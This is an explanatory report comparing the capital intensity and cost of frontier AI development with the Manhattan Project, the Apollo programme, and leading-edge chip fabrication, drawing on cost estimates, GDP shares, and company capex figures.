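# The capital intensity of frontier AI compared with the Manhattan Project, Apollo and chip fabrication

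## What capital intensity is and how it is measured

Capital intensity is the amount a producer must invest in long-lived plant and equipment relative to what it produces. Railways, power stations and chip factories are capital-intensive, while law firms and most software companies are not. Economists use the measure to compare industries. People who forecast or govern artificial intelligence also use it to judge how many actors will be able to afford a technology and whether a government could keep track of them. They usually compare AI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States between 1942 and 1946, the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon, and the factories that make the most advanced chips.

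The cost of AI relative to the economy depends on what one counts. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on training Grok 4, a model it released in 2025. That was less than 0.002% of US GDP, which was then about $31.2 trillion a year (Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress, 2026). Building data centres is far more expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is about 2.2% of current US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached 0.4% of GDP in their peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The finished model is a file that costs very little to store,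 since a trillion numbers at one byte each take up a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk drive.

So AI is roughly 250 times smaller than Apollo at its peak, or five times larger, or almost free.

### Training runs, weights and data centres

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer feeds the model a large amount of data, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, and the final run produces the model that the developer releases. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

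Inference is running a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to produce answers or actions. Companies measure this work in tokens, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes.

Both activities use compute, meaning computing work or the capacity to do it. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, or more loosely in chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip that serves as a common unit. A hundred thousand H100s would need a little over a hundred days to do that much work.

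The data centres that house, power and cool AI chips are highly capital-intensive. A typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The up-front cost equals about forty years of operating costs, and the chips will be obsolete long before then.

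A training run can cost $490 million when the plant costs $38 billion because the run occupies the plant for a few months, and the estimate includes only the cost of using the plant for those months. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) sets out the standard method: multiply the chip-hours by a depreciated hardware cost, add 23% for the network that links the chips, and add the energy. Epoch AI used a version of this method for Grok 4, along with a simpler one that multiplies the chip-hours by a market rental price of about $2 each. Both gave a median of $490 million. Their agreement adds only limited support for the figure, since both methods use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from public statements by xAI that it calls vague.

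The cost of a run is therefore something like a rental charge. It measures what the run used up, rather than the assets that the developer or someone else had to own before it could start.

There is also no separate plant for each activity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its compute in its IPO prospectus as a single resource shared across all workloads. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal use. Statistics for data-centre spending combine all of these uses.

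### Capital intensity for a firm and for a programme

The term has two senses in discussions of AI. For a firm, the usual measure is a ratio of two lines in its accounts:

Capital intensity of a firm = capital expenditure in a period ÷ revenue in the same period

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last longer than a year, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon's capex was $75.8 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of figures from the *Financial Times*. Amazon's revenue was almost $202 billion, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Its capex was therefore 38% of its revenue. Microsoft's was 49%, based on the same two sources.

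Amazon spent far more than Microsoft but has a lower ratio, because sales from its very large retail business increase the denominator. Its cloud business, which rents out computing, took in $46 billion. Dividing the whole company's capex by that figure would give 165%, which is too high because some of the capex goes to warehouses and vans. The true ratio for the computing business is between 38% and 165%, and the published totals are not detailed enough to narrow that range.

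Renting causes a worse distortion. The Chinese developer MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development compute (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Under the formula above, that compute adds nothing to MiniMax's capital intensity, because the capital appears in its suppliers' accounts. Anthropic likewise buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An alternative is to put a developer's whole compute bill in the numerator. For Anthropic this gives 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, against 201% a year earlier. The ratio fell because revenue grew fourteenfold, not because the technology became four times less demanding. Anthropic links the change to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead of need. In an industry growing this fast, the ratio for any one period depends partly on how far ahead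 developers buy capacity.

The second sense applies to a national programme, which may have no revenue at all. Here the measure is a share of the economy:

Peak-year share of GDP = spending in the programme's most expensive year ÷ GDP in that same year

Apollo spent $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, when US GDP was roughly $750 billion, which gives 0.4%.

Strictly speaking, spending as a share of GDP is not capital intensity. Much of the spending is on wages and research, and Apollo's largest single item was the Saturn V, a rocket that could be used only once. The ratio shows how large a commitment a country made, and it allows comparison between economies of very different size and price level. People who bring up the Manhattan Project usually want that comparison, so the loose use of the term has persisted.

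Unlike the historical cases, AI has no programme office or budget line, so measuring its capital intensity requires deciding which spending to count. Fitzgerald adds up four companies' worldwide capex. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, instead counts what all American businesses spend on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres, getting 2.5% of GDP for the third quarter of 2026. But the same category averaged 1.3% from 2009 to 2024, so only about half of that spending is new. The choice of numerator can thus double or halve the result. The denominator hardly matters by comparison. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised real growth for that quarter to an annual rate of 4.3%, from about 3.4% in the first estimate, these shares changed by less than a hundredth of a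 percentage point.

### Four costs under one label

"What AI costs" may refer to any of four things, and they differ by many orders of magnitude.

The first-copy cost is what it takes to produce the first working instance of something. For an AI model, this is more than the cost of the final training run, which is the figure people often quote. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development at around $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other development work. Some of that work will also have served later models, so not all of it can be charged to the 2024 models. The first-copy cost also includes staff costs, which these compute figures leave out.

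Copying a trained model means copying a file, which costs little more than storage and a network connection. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, while the developer of a closed model relies on security to prevent copying. In either case, a copy is useful only to someone with the hardware to run it.

Each use of a model also costs money, because inference occupies chips and draws power, and prices give a rough idea of how much. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, while Meta charged $1.25 and $4.25 for the less capable Muse Spark, according to Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse*. At those prices, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 1,000 would cost seven cents on Astra and under one cent on Muse Spark. The supplier's cost may be well below the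 price. Anthropic, for example, spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion from them.

The fourth is the replication cost, which is what a rival must pay to obtain a capability that already exists. The rival may copy the weights, retrain a similar model from scratch, or train a model on the original's outputs. Denain and Wu explain that this could be much cheaper than going first if most of the original spending went on finding out what works. A follower can skip much of that spending by reading publications, picking up rumours, studying the leading model's behaviour, or just knowing that the capability is possible. They tested this idea by checking whether followers devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax did (about 23%, against 10% for OpenAI), but Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was at 12%. They consider the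 evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

Economists have a name for one pattern among these costs. An information good is a product whose first copy is expensive and whose further copies are nearly free, such as a film, a database or a computer program. The arithmetic is simple:

Average cost per copy = first-copy cost ÷ number of copies + cost of making one more copy

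If the first copy costs $490 million and further copies are free, the cost per user is $490 with a million users and $4.90 with a hundred million. This gives large sellers a great advantage. But anyone who gets hold of a copy can undercut them, which is why producers of information goods rely so heavily on copyright and secrecy.

Nuclear weapons do not fit the pattern because, although the design is information, every further bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them have to keep working. Model weights fit it very well, but a model offered as a service fits it less well. Each additional answer from a frontier model takes up time on expensive chips, whereas a film costs the studio nothing when one more person watches it at home. A company that gains a hundred million users needs the data centres to serve them.

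### What it means to code a technology

Coding a technology means scoring it on a defined attribute so that it can be compared with others. The Congressional Research Service did something similar when it asked whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo were good models for federal energy research. It compared the three on four criteria: funding, the perception of a threat, the clarity of the goal, and who the customer was. Congress could have matched the funding, but the cases differed on the other criteria. Energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private buyers would want, while the bomb and the Moon landing each had a single goal and a single customer, the government. The Service concluded that these differences might limit what the two precedents could teach about energy policy.

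Forecasters code technologies, meaning they score them on chosen attributes, because a new technology has a short record of its own. To estimate how widely advanced AI will spread, they can collect older technologies whose history is known, score each on the attributes that seem to matter for spread, and give most weight to those with scores close to AI's. Suppose the attribute is capital cost, scored from one to five, with nuclear weapons at five and encryption software at one. Eighty years after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons. Strong encryption is in practically every phone, despite American attempts in the 1990s to control its export. Forecasters would start by expecting few owners if AI scores five and nearly universal ownership if it scores one, and could then adjust that estimate as evidence comes in.

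The score depends on choices that a one-word label doesn't show: which of the four costs the coder uses, whether the unit is a training run, a company or a whole industry, and the date of the measurement. Two careful people who agree on the facts could put AI at opposite ends of the scale if one looked at Grok 4's training run and the other at the hyperscalers' capex.

One of two competing views of AI holds that it is a concentrated technology, and governable in the narrow sense that an authority can find, count and restrict the few actors or inputs it depends on. This view starts from the cost of producing the first copy of a model and of serving users at scale. Gigawatt data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Few organisations can afford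 a site of this size, and it would be hard to hide.

Under the rival code, AI is software that diffuses, and the starting point is the cost of copying and replicating it. Supporters can cite MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute over a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's $5 billion, and still had models to sell. Both codes may also be right at different times, if a capability that only a few companies can afford to create becomes cheap for others to run and reproduce some years later. In that case, a forecaster would learn very little from a score without a date.

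## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2.2 billion in the money of the time, and Apollo cost roughly nine times that. As a share of the economy in their most expensive years, however, the two programmes were about the same size. The Congressional Research Service gives these figures:

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 | Fiscal 1960–1973 |
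| Total, money of the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak year | 1946 (doubtful) | 1966 |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal outlays in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |

Apollo took more than twice the Manhattan Project's share of federal outlays (everything the US government spends in a year) because total outlays were much smaller relative to the economy in 1966 than during the Second World War. Dividing each project's share of GDP by its share of outlays puts total outlays at about 18% of GDP in 1966 and about 40% at the height of the Manhattan Project.

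The bomb accounted for a small part of what the United States spent on the Second World War, which was around $300 billion. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Manhattan Project* that the B-29, the aircraft that dropped the bomb, cost about $3 billion to develop and build.

The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, were recommending an all-out programme at $400 million, which President Roosevelt approved. The project eventually cost $2.2 billion, more than five times that amount. Congress did little to restrain spending, since in February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what the money was for.

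### The peak year of the Manhattan Project

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the Manhattan Project's peak year, which can't be right. The project had already spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, according to site accounts that Brookings reproduces from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the Atomic Energy Commission. That leaves about $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion total for 1946.

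The other evidence points to 1944, which Brookings names as the year of highest spending. Stan Norris, the biographer of the general who ran the project, pointed out in a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the monthly costs in Hewlett and Anderson's appendix peak in August 1944. Employment peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Counting by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June, would not make the other date correct, because August 1944 fell in fiscal 1945.

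The 0.4% survives the correction. Wellerstein puts the Army's average spending in 1944 at $2.5 million a day, or about $915 million for the year, when US GDP was about $224 billion:

$0.915 billion ÷ $224 billion = 0.41%

The Service's two percentages also fit 1944 or 1945 better than the year it printed beside them. Together they imply that federal spending was about 40% of GDP. It was about that high in the last two years of the war but had fallen to about a quarter of GDP by fiscal 1946. The most likely explanation is that the Service calculated the shares for the right year but labeled them with the wrong one.

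### Why published comparisons disagree

Other writers who compare AI with these programmes give quite different shares, mostly because of arithmetic and definitions. Each number can be traced to its source.

In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the Manhattan Project's peak single-year spending at $36 billion in 2025 dollars, or 0.9% of GDP. But consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so $36 billion today was about $2 billion then, which is the cost of the entire project. Dividing that by 1945 GDP, about $228 billion, gives 0.88%, so he has compared several years of spending with one year of output. Dividing 1944 spending by 1944 GDP gives 0.4%.

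Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost?* instead divides the $1.89 billion by the combined GDP of 1942 to 1946, which gives 0.18%. This average is legitimate but slightly low, because the spending stops at the end of 1945 and the GDP includes 1946. The same accounts can therefore give 0.18%, 0.4% or 0.9%.

Dividing a programme's cumulative cost by a single year's GDP overstates its share of GDP, and the error grows with the programme's length. This calculation roughly doubles the share for the Manhattan Project, which spent nearly half its money in one year. Apollo's spending was spread over fourteen fiscal years, so the same calculation would raise its share from 0.4% to 2.6%. Adding up several years of data-centre investment and comparing the sum with current GDP is the same error.

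The usual problem with cost figures for Apollo is that they include all of NASA's spending. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, use 0.8% of GDP at Apollo's peak to estimate how much computing power a national AI project could buy. They say that this is NASA's share, but a reader who remembers only the number will conclude that Apollo was twice as large as the Manhattan Project. Tunguz's 0.7% for Apollo is also NASA's share. His $59 billion in 2025 dollars was about $5.9 billion in 1966, about twice the $3.0 billion that the Congressional Research Service attributes to Apollo in that year.

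The Service's figure for all of NASA in 1966 is only $4.5 billion, which would be 0.6% of GDP and matches neither. The mismatch comes from the Service's source for its Apollo data, a table compiled by Richard Orloff and hosted by NASA's history office. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went back to NASA's annual budget submissions and found that the table's "NASA Total" column covers only the research and development account, leaving out construction and administration. He also found that the table lists fiscal 1962 spending on tests that NASA had requested but apparently never carried out, and that it shows nothing for the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

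Those faults also affect the 0.4% figure. Dreier estimates Apollo's direct costs at $20.6 billion, while the Service reports $19.4 billion. Adding ground facilities, government salaries and the tracking network brings his total to $25.8 billion, within 1.6% of the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. If the costs missing from the Service's figure were spread over the years in the same way as the rest, Apollo's spending in 1966 would rise from $3.0 billion to about $4.0 billion, or a little over 0.5% of GDP. This rough estimate is probably high, because NASA did much of the construction before 1966. Using it, the hyperscalers' planned spending for 2026 would be about four times Apollo's peak as a share of GDP, rather than five.

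No accounting rule defines which spending belongs to Apollo. Dreier includes work done on the Saturn rockets before the programme formally began, because NASA used them mainly to reach the Moon. He excludes Project Gemini, in which astronauts practised docking in Earth orbit, and the robotic probes that mapped the lunar surface. Including them would bring the total to $28 billion. He also found an undated NASA note about a meeting held to agree on Apollo's cost, where attendees reported discrepancies of 15% to 20% and reached no conclusion.

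### Converting old dollars into new ones

Inflation adjustment produces the widest gap of all. Apollo cost $98 billion in the Congressional Research Service's 2008 dollars and $309 billion in 2025 dollars in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, which presents Dreier's data. The second figure is more than three times the first, and three separate choices account for the difference:

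| Step | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, in 2008 dollars | | $98 billion |
| Widen the scope from $19.4 billion to $25.8 billion of original spending | 1.33 | $130 billion |
| Move from 2008 to 2025 prices, with the price index for GDP | about 1.47 | about $191 billion |
| Replace that index with NASA's own | about 1.6 | $309 billion |

The last factor is the largest of the three, though it is the remainder after the other two and so includes any error in them. A GDP price index tracks the prices of everything the economy produces. NASA's New Start Index tracks the prices of what goes into aerospace projects, which have risen faster. An average Apollo dollar becomes about $7.40 in 2025 with the GDP index and about $12 with NASA's. With consumer prices, which Tunguz uses, a 1966 dollar becomes about $10.

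Dreier prefers NASA's index because it estimates what NASA would have to spend on Apollo now. That is useful for planning a Moon landing, but the GDP index is better for measuring how much the country gave up, since the money could have bought other things. His method also improves on many conversions by adjusting each year's spending separately. Most of the spending on the Saturn rockets came early, when prices were lower, so it rises by a factor of 12.6, while development and operations spending came later and rises by a factor of about 10.

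The Manhattan Project's cost is also hard to convert into later prices. Brookings converts $1.89 billion into $21.6 billion at 1996 prices, and the Congressional Research Service converts $2.2 billion into $22 billion at 2008 prices. The second figure covers an extra year of spending and twelve more years of inflation, yet the two are almost equal. Wellerstein gives a range of $30–50 billion in today's money, depending on the conversion. Peak-year share of GDP needs no such conversion, so it is the safer measure for comparing either programme with AI.

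### Where the money went

The two programmes spent similar shares of GDP on very different things. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the bomb's cost by site, using Hewlett and Anderson's figures to the end of 1945. The last column shows how much of each sum they classed as plant rather than operations.

| Site or item | Cost | Share of total | Plant as a share of the item |
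|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% | 61% |
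| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% | 59% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% | 73% |

About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed the bomb, accounted for 4%. Wellerstein concludes that the project was more industrial production than scientific research. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that scientists alone could not have made the bomb, and he regretted that they sometimes talked as if they had.

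The 73% figure is uncertain because Hewlett and Anderson did not define "plant". Wellerstein guesses that it means construction and other one-off costs. Hewlett and Anderson classed 91% of general research and development as plant, which seems too high if the term covers only buildings and machines. But even without that item, plant makes up 70% of total spending, so the programme was capital-intensive by any reasonable definition.

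Much of that capital paid for insurance against failure. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, could not wait to find out which method of making fissile material would work best, so he built plants for several at once. The two largest enrichment plants at Oak Ridge relied on different physical principles and together took 52% of the budget. Hanford made plutonium in reactors. The project also built heavy-water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for those reactors, but made little use of what they produced. In the summer of 1944, both of the big Oak Ridge plants were in trouble, and it was still uncertain whether either would deliver in time.

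By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four bombs, one of which the United States did not use. Brookings divides the project's cost by four and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That figure is misleading as the price of a bomb, because the plants could keep producing material for more. Most of the money went on what was needed to make the first bomb, and the next one would have cost only its materials, labour and power. Wellerstein looked into that cost and found that the wartime accounts do not allow a good estimate.

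Most of Apollo's money went on hardware that flew once. Of the $25.8 billion total, the Planetary Society attributes $9.4 billion (36%) to launch vehicles, $8.1 billion (31%) to spacecraft, $3.1 billion (12%) to development and operations, and $5.2 billion (20%) to ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The Saturn V rocket alone cost $6.6 billion. Some of the money bought lasting assets, including the space centres now called Johnson, Kennedy and Stennis, but plant made up at most about a fifth of the total, because the last category also includes salaries and overhead. Apollo therefore scores low on the strict definition of capital intensity, while the Manhattan Project scores high, even though the two look the same when compared only on the 0.4%.

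### How nuclear weapons spread

The United States took about three years from the start of full-scale work to build a bomb, and none of the other eight nuclear-armed states has matched that pace. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered a crash programme. Britain took almost six years from its decision in January 1947, and China almost ten from its decision in January 1955. These countries had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union also had information from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain had sent scientists to work on it.

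The money cost of the Soviet bomb is hard to estimate because the state set prices and used prisoners as labourers. Head counts are a better guide. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the American project up to August 1945, counting everyone who passed through it. He has seen estimates of about 600,000 for the Soviet project, out of a population of some 170 million. In both countries this was roughly one person in 300. The comparison is weak, because the Soviet figure is second-hand and Soviet builders had fewer machines, but it gives no sign that being second made the bomb cheap to build.

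A follower could have saved a lot by building one type of plant instead of several, but it would still have needed a plant. Denain and Wu expect AI developers who copy a leader to make the same kind of saving.

The physics of the bomb was easier to obtain than the industry needed to build one. Physicists in several countries understood chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors well before August 1945. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report, which was mostly about physics because little of the physics was secret. The government left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering experience that went into the factories. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb requires, and separating it takes a large industrial operation because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium requires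 reactors and chemical plants that handle intensely radioactive material. Even with all the published information, a state still had to build the facilities for one of these materials, train people to run them and keep them running for years.

Germany's case supports this. Its scientists were wrong about several things but not far behind in their general understanding, and in early 1942 the German army judged that a bomb was technically feasible. It declined to build one because of the expense, risk and time required, and because it expected to win the war soon. The German programme never reached the industrial stage. British scientists concluded that building a bomb was realistic for the United States or Germany but very risky for a country in Britain's wartime position.

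Even for nuclear weapons, technical progress over the decades somewhat reduced the capital that a newcomer needed. Groves's organisation tried to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges but essentially gave up on them in 1944. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union perfected the method after the war, and it uses far less electricity than the main process used at Oak Ridge. Pakistan later built its nuclear weapons programme around it. Newcomers still needed the fissile material itself, which is why people who want to govern AI through its hardware sometimes compare compute to it.

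### Why nobody repeated Apollo

Cost alone does not determine how many countries acquire a technology. Apollo and the Manhattan Project peaked at similar shares of GDP, and no treaty forbade crewed lunar landings, yet fewer countries have landed people on the Moon than have built the bomb. The United States made six landings between July 1969 and December 1972, and no other country has made one. The Soviet Union abandoned its attempt in the 1970s after its lunar rocket failed on all four launches.

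The two projects differed in what a second country would have got for its money. A nuclear weapon is useful to its owner even if others have one, and a rival's bomb is a strong reason to build your own. Much of what the United States bought with Apollo was the prestige of being first to the Moon, which no other country could win after July 1969. The programme's formal goals included science, but the decision to pay for it followed the first Soviet spaceflights, and the goal that caught the public's attention was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union did.

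The same logic applied to the United States. Spending on Apollo peaked three years before the first landing, as is normal for a project whose main expense is development, and NASA's overall budget fell sharply with it. In its 1973 budget proposal, NASA wrote that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested no more money for the program. NASA still had the expertise and the launch pads, but the government had lost interest.

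The government was the only customer for both technologies. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over the bomb plants in January 1947 and continued production. After the government stopped buying Moon missions, no private buyer could take its place. When the United States decided to return to the Moon, it proceeded much more slowly. In 2019 Dreier counted about $5 billion a year for the new rocket, capsule and ground systems, plus a proposed $1.6 billion for the landing effort. Together that was about 0.03% of GDP, less than a tenth of Apollo's share in 1966.

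## What it costs to make leading-edge chips

A factory for the most advanced chips costs about $28–30 billion, according to an analyst's estimate in Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*. That is close to the low end of Wellerstein's range for the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, is trying to build and equip around 20 factories at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It used to build four or five at a time. Unlike the Manhattan Project, TSMC has to earn its money back from customers, which largely explains why so few companies try to make leading-edge chips.

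### Why a fab is so expensive

A chip factory, or fab, builds chips in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film and dissolve part of it. They then etch away or add material where the wafer is bare, and strip off the remaining film. Including the cleaning, heating, polishing and inspection in between, an advanced chip takes many hundreds of steps and about three months to make.

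Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 500 steps succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 61% of the chips would work (0.999^500 = 0.61). At 99.99%, the figure would be 95%. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so chips are made in clean rooms with constantly filtered air and tight limits on temperature and vibration. Defects affect large AI chips most, because a bigger chip is more likely to have a flaw.

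The most expensive machines project the patterns. For the finest layers, fabs use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025, according to its *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* puts the revenue from them at €11.6 billion, which is about €240 million ($290 million) per machine. Four of the 48 were a newer type, called EXE, that prints finer features. ASML sold two more EXE machines than the year before, and its revenue from them rose by €0.7 billion. That suggests a price of around €350 million each, though the estimate is loose because it assumes the price did not change between the two years.

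A lithography machine prints one layer on one wafer about every 30 seconds, according to *The price of independence*, from the IET, the British engineering institution. If each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month would need about a dozen machines running around the clock, which would cost nearly €3 billion.

The company also has to develop the manufacturing process. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, estimate that a new fab costs $7 billion and that designing a new generation of chips and getting it into production costs roughly another $7 billion.

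A fab costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy. The $28–30 billion estimate is for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. If the owner spreads $29 billion over five years of full production, the plant alone adds this much to each wafer:

$29 billion ÷ (50,000 wafers × 60 months) = about $9,700

The charge rises to about $13,800 at 70% of capacity, excluding the cost of silicon, power and wages. TSMC's fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

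The owner also has limited time to charge the highest prices. Chipmakers label each generation of their process, or node, with a length such as 5 or 2 nanometres, although the label no longer describes the size of every feature. A new node arrives every two or three years, and the customers who pay most then move to it. The old fab still has value. Semiconductor Engineering's *Legacy Process Nodes Going Strong* describes companies making good profits on equipment more than 20 years old, because they finished paying for it long ago. Owners can also move machines to a newer process, and TSMC is converting some of its 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. But Creative Strategies reports that chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their equipment at the last major transition and can reuse much less at the newest nodes, which change both the transistor and the way power reaches it.

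### Rock's law

Rock's law holds that the cost of a fab doubles every four years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, attributed it to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Moore's own law holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

Accounts of the origin of Rock's law differ. Conversable Economist dates it to about 1965, but Intel did not exist until 1968. IET says Rock observed in the late 1990s that the cost had risen from $12,000 to $12 million in about thirty years. Those sums are far too small for a whole fab and look more like the prices of single machines. They also imply a doubling every three years, rather than every four as in Rock's law.

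Costs have risen more slowly than the law's rate of doubling every four years, or 19% a year. Thompson and Spanuth report in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (the later version, in *Communications of the ACM*) that the investment needed for a leading-edge fab rose 11% a year over 25 years, doubling about every six and a half years. The rate is 13% if the cost of developing the process is included.

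More recent estimates from Creative Strategies also show costs rising by about 11% a year. They put the cost of 50,000 wafers a month of capacity at about $16 billion for the 5-nanometre node, which entered production in 2020, and about $29 billion for the 2-nanometre node, which TSMC began producing in late 2025. These estimates are more useful than most published fab prices because they hold capacity constant. A 2003 trade headline in Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production* provides a rougher check. It puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at $4 billion, which would have grown to over $200 billion by now if Rock's law had held.

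### TSMC's capital spending

TSMC has doubled its annual capital expenditure since 2021, but its revenue has tripled, so its capital intensity has fallen:

| | Capex | Revenue | Capex ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (planned capex) | $30 billion | about $57 billion | 53% |
| 2025 (guidance for capex) | $40–42 billion | about $122 billion | 33–34% |
| 2026 (guidance) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

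The 2021 plan comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Wars Begin* (2021), and the 2025 guidance comes from Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) gives the 2026 capex budget and fourth-quarter revenue forecast. Adding the midpoint of that revenue forecast to nine-month sales of NT$3.89 trillion, from Infobae's *TSMC eleva un 68,5% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026), gives 2026 revenue of about $176 billion. The 2025 revenue is that figure divided by 1.44, based on TSMC's forecast of 44% growth.

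TSMC's capital spending as a share of revenue varies enough between quarters that a single quarter can mislead. It spent $15.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC (2026), or 39% of its revenue. In the third quarter it spent $13.84 billion and took in $46.72 billion, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, so the share fell to 30%. For all of 2026 it is 34–36%, compared with about 38% for Amazon and about 49% for Microsoft. By this measure, the usual one for a firm, Amazon and Microsoft are both more capital-intensive than the company that makes the world's most advanced chips.

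Intel planned to spend $20 billion in 2021, about 25% of its $79 billion revenue. The research firm IC Insights expected TSMC and Samsung together to spend more than $50 billion a year from then on, which would leave roughly $20 billion for Samsung after TSMC's share. Intel therefore planned to spend about as much as Samsung, when both Samsung and TSMC had already overtaken it technically.

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, is much less capital-intensive than the chipmakers that buy them. Its capex in 2025 was €1.6 billion, or 5% of its revenue of €32.7 billion, and it spent three times as much on research and development.

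TSMC's planned capex for 2026 is about 0.05% of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion. On the rough assumption that TSMC accounts for a quarter to a third of all chipmakers' capital spending, the industry invests about $190–250 billion a year, or 0.15–0.2% of world GDP. TSMC's capex is about 6% of Taiwan's GDP of roughly $1 trillion, fifteen times the share of US GDP that Apollo reached. That comparison exaggerates the burden on Taiwan, because TSMC's customers pay for the investment, much of the equipment comes from abroad, and some of the fabs are in other countries. Morningstar puts TSMC's planned investment in Arizona alone at $265 billion over several years.

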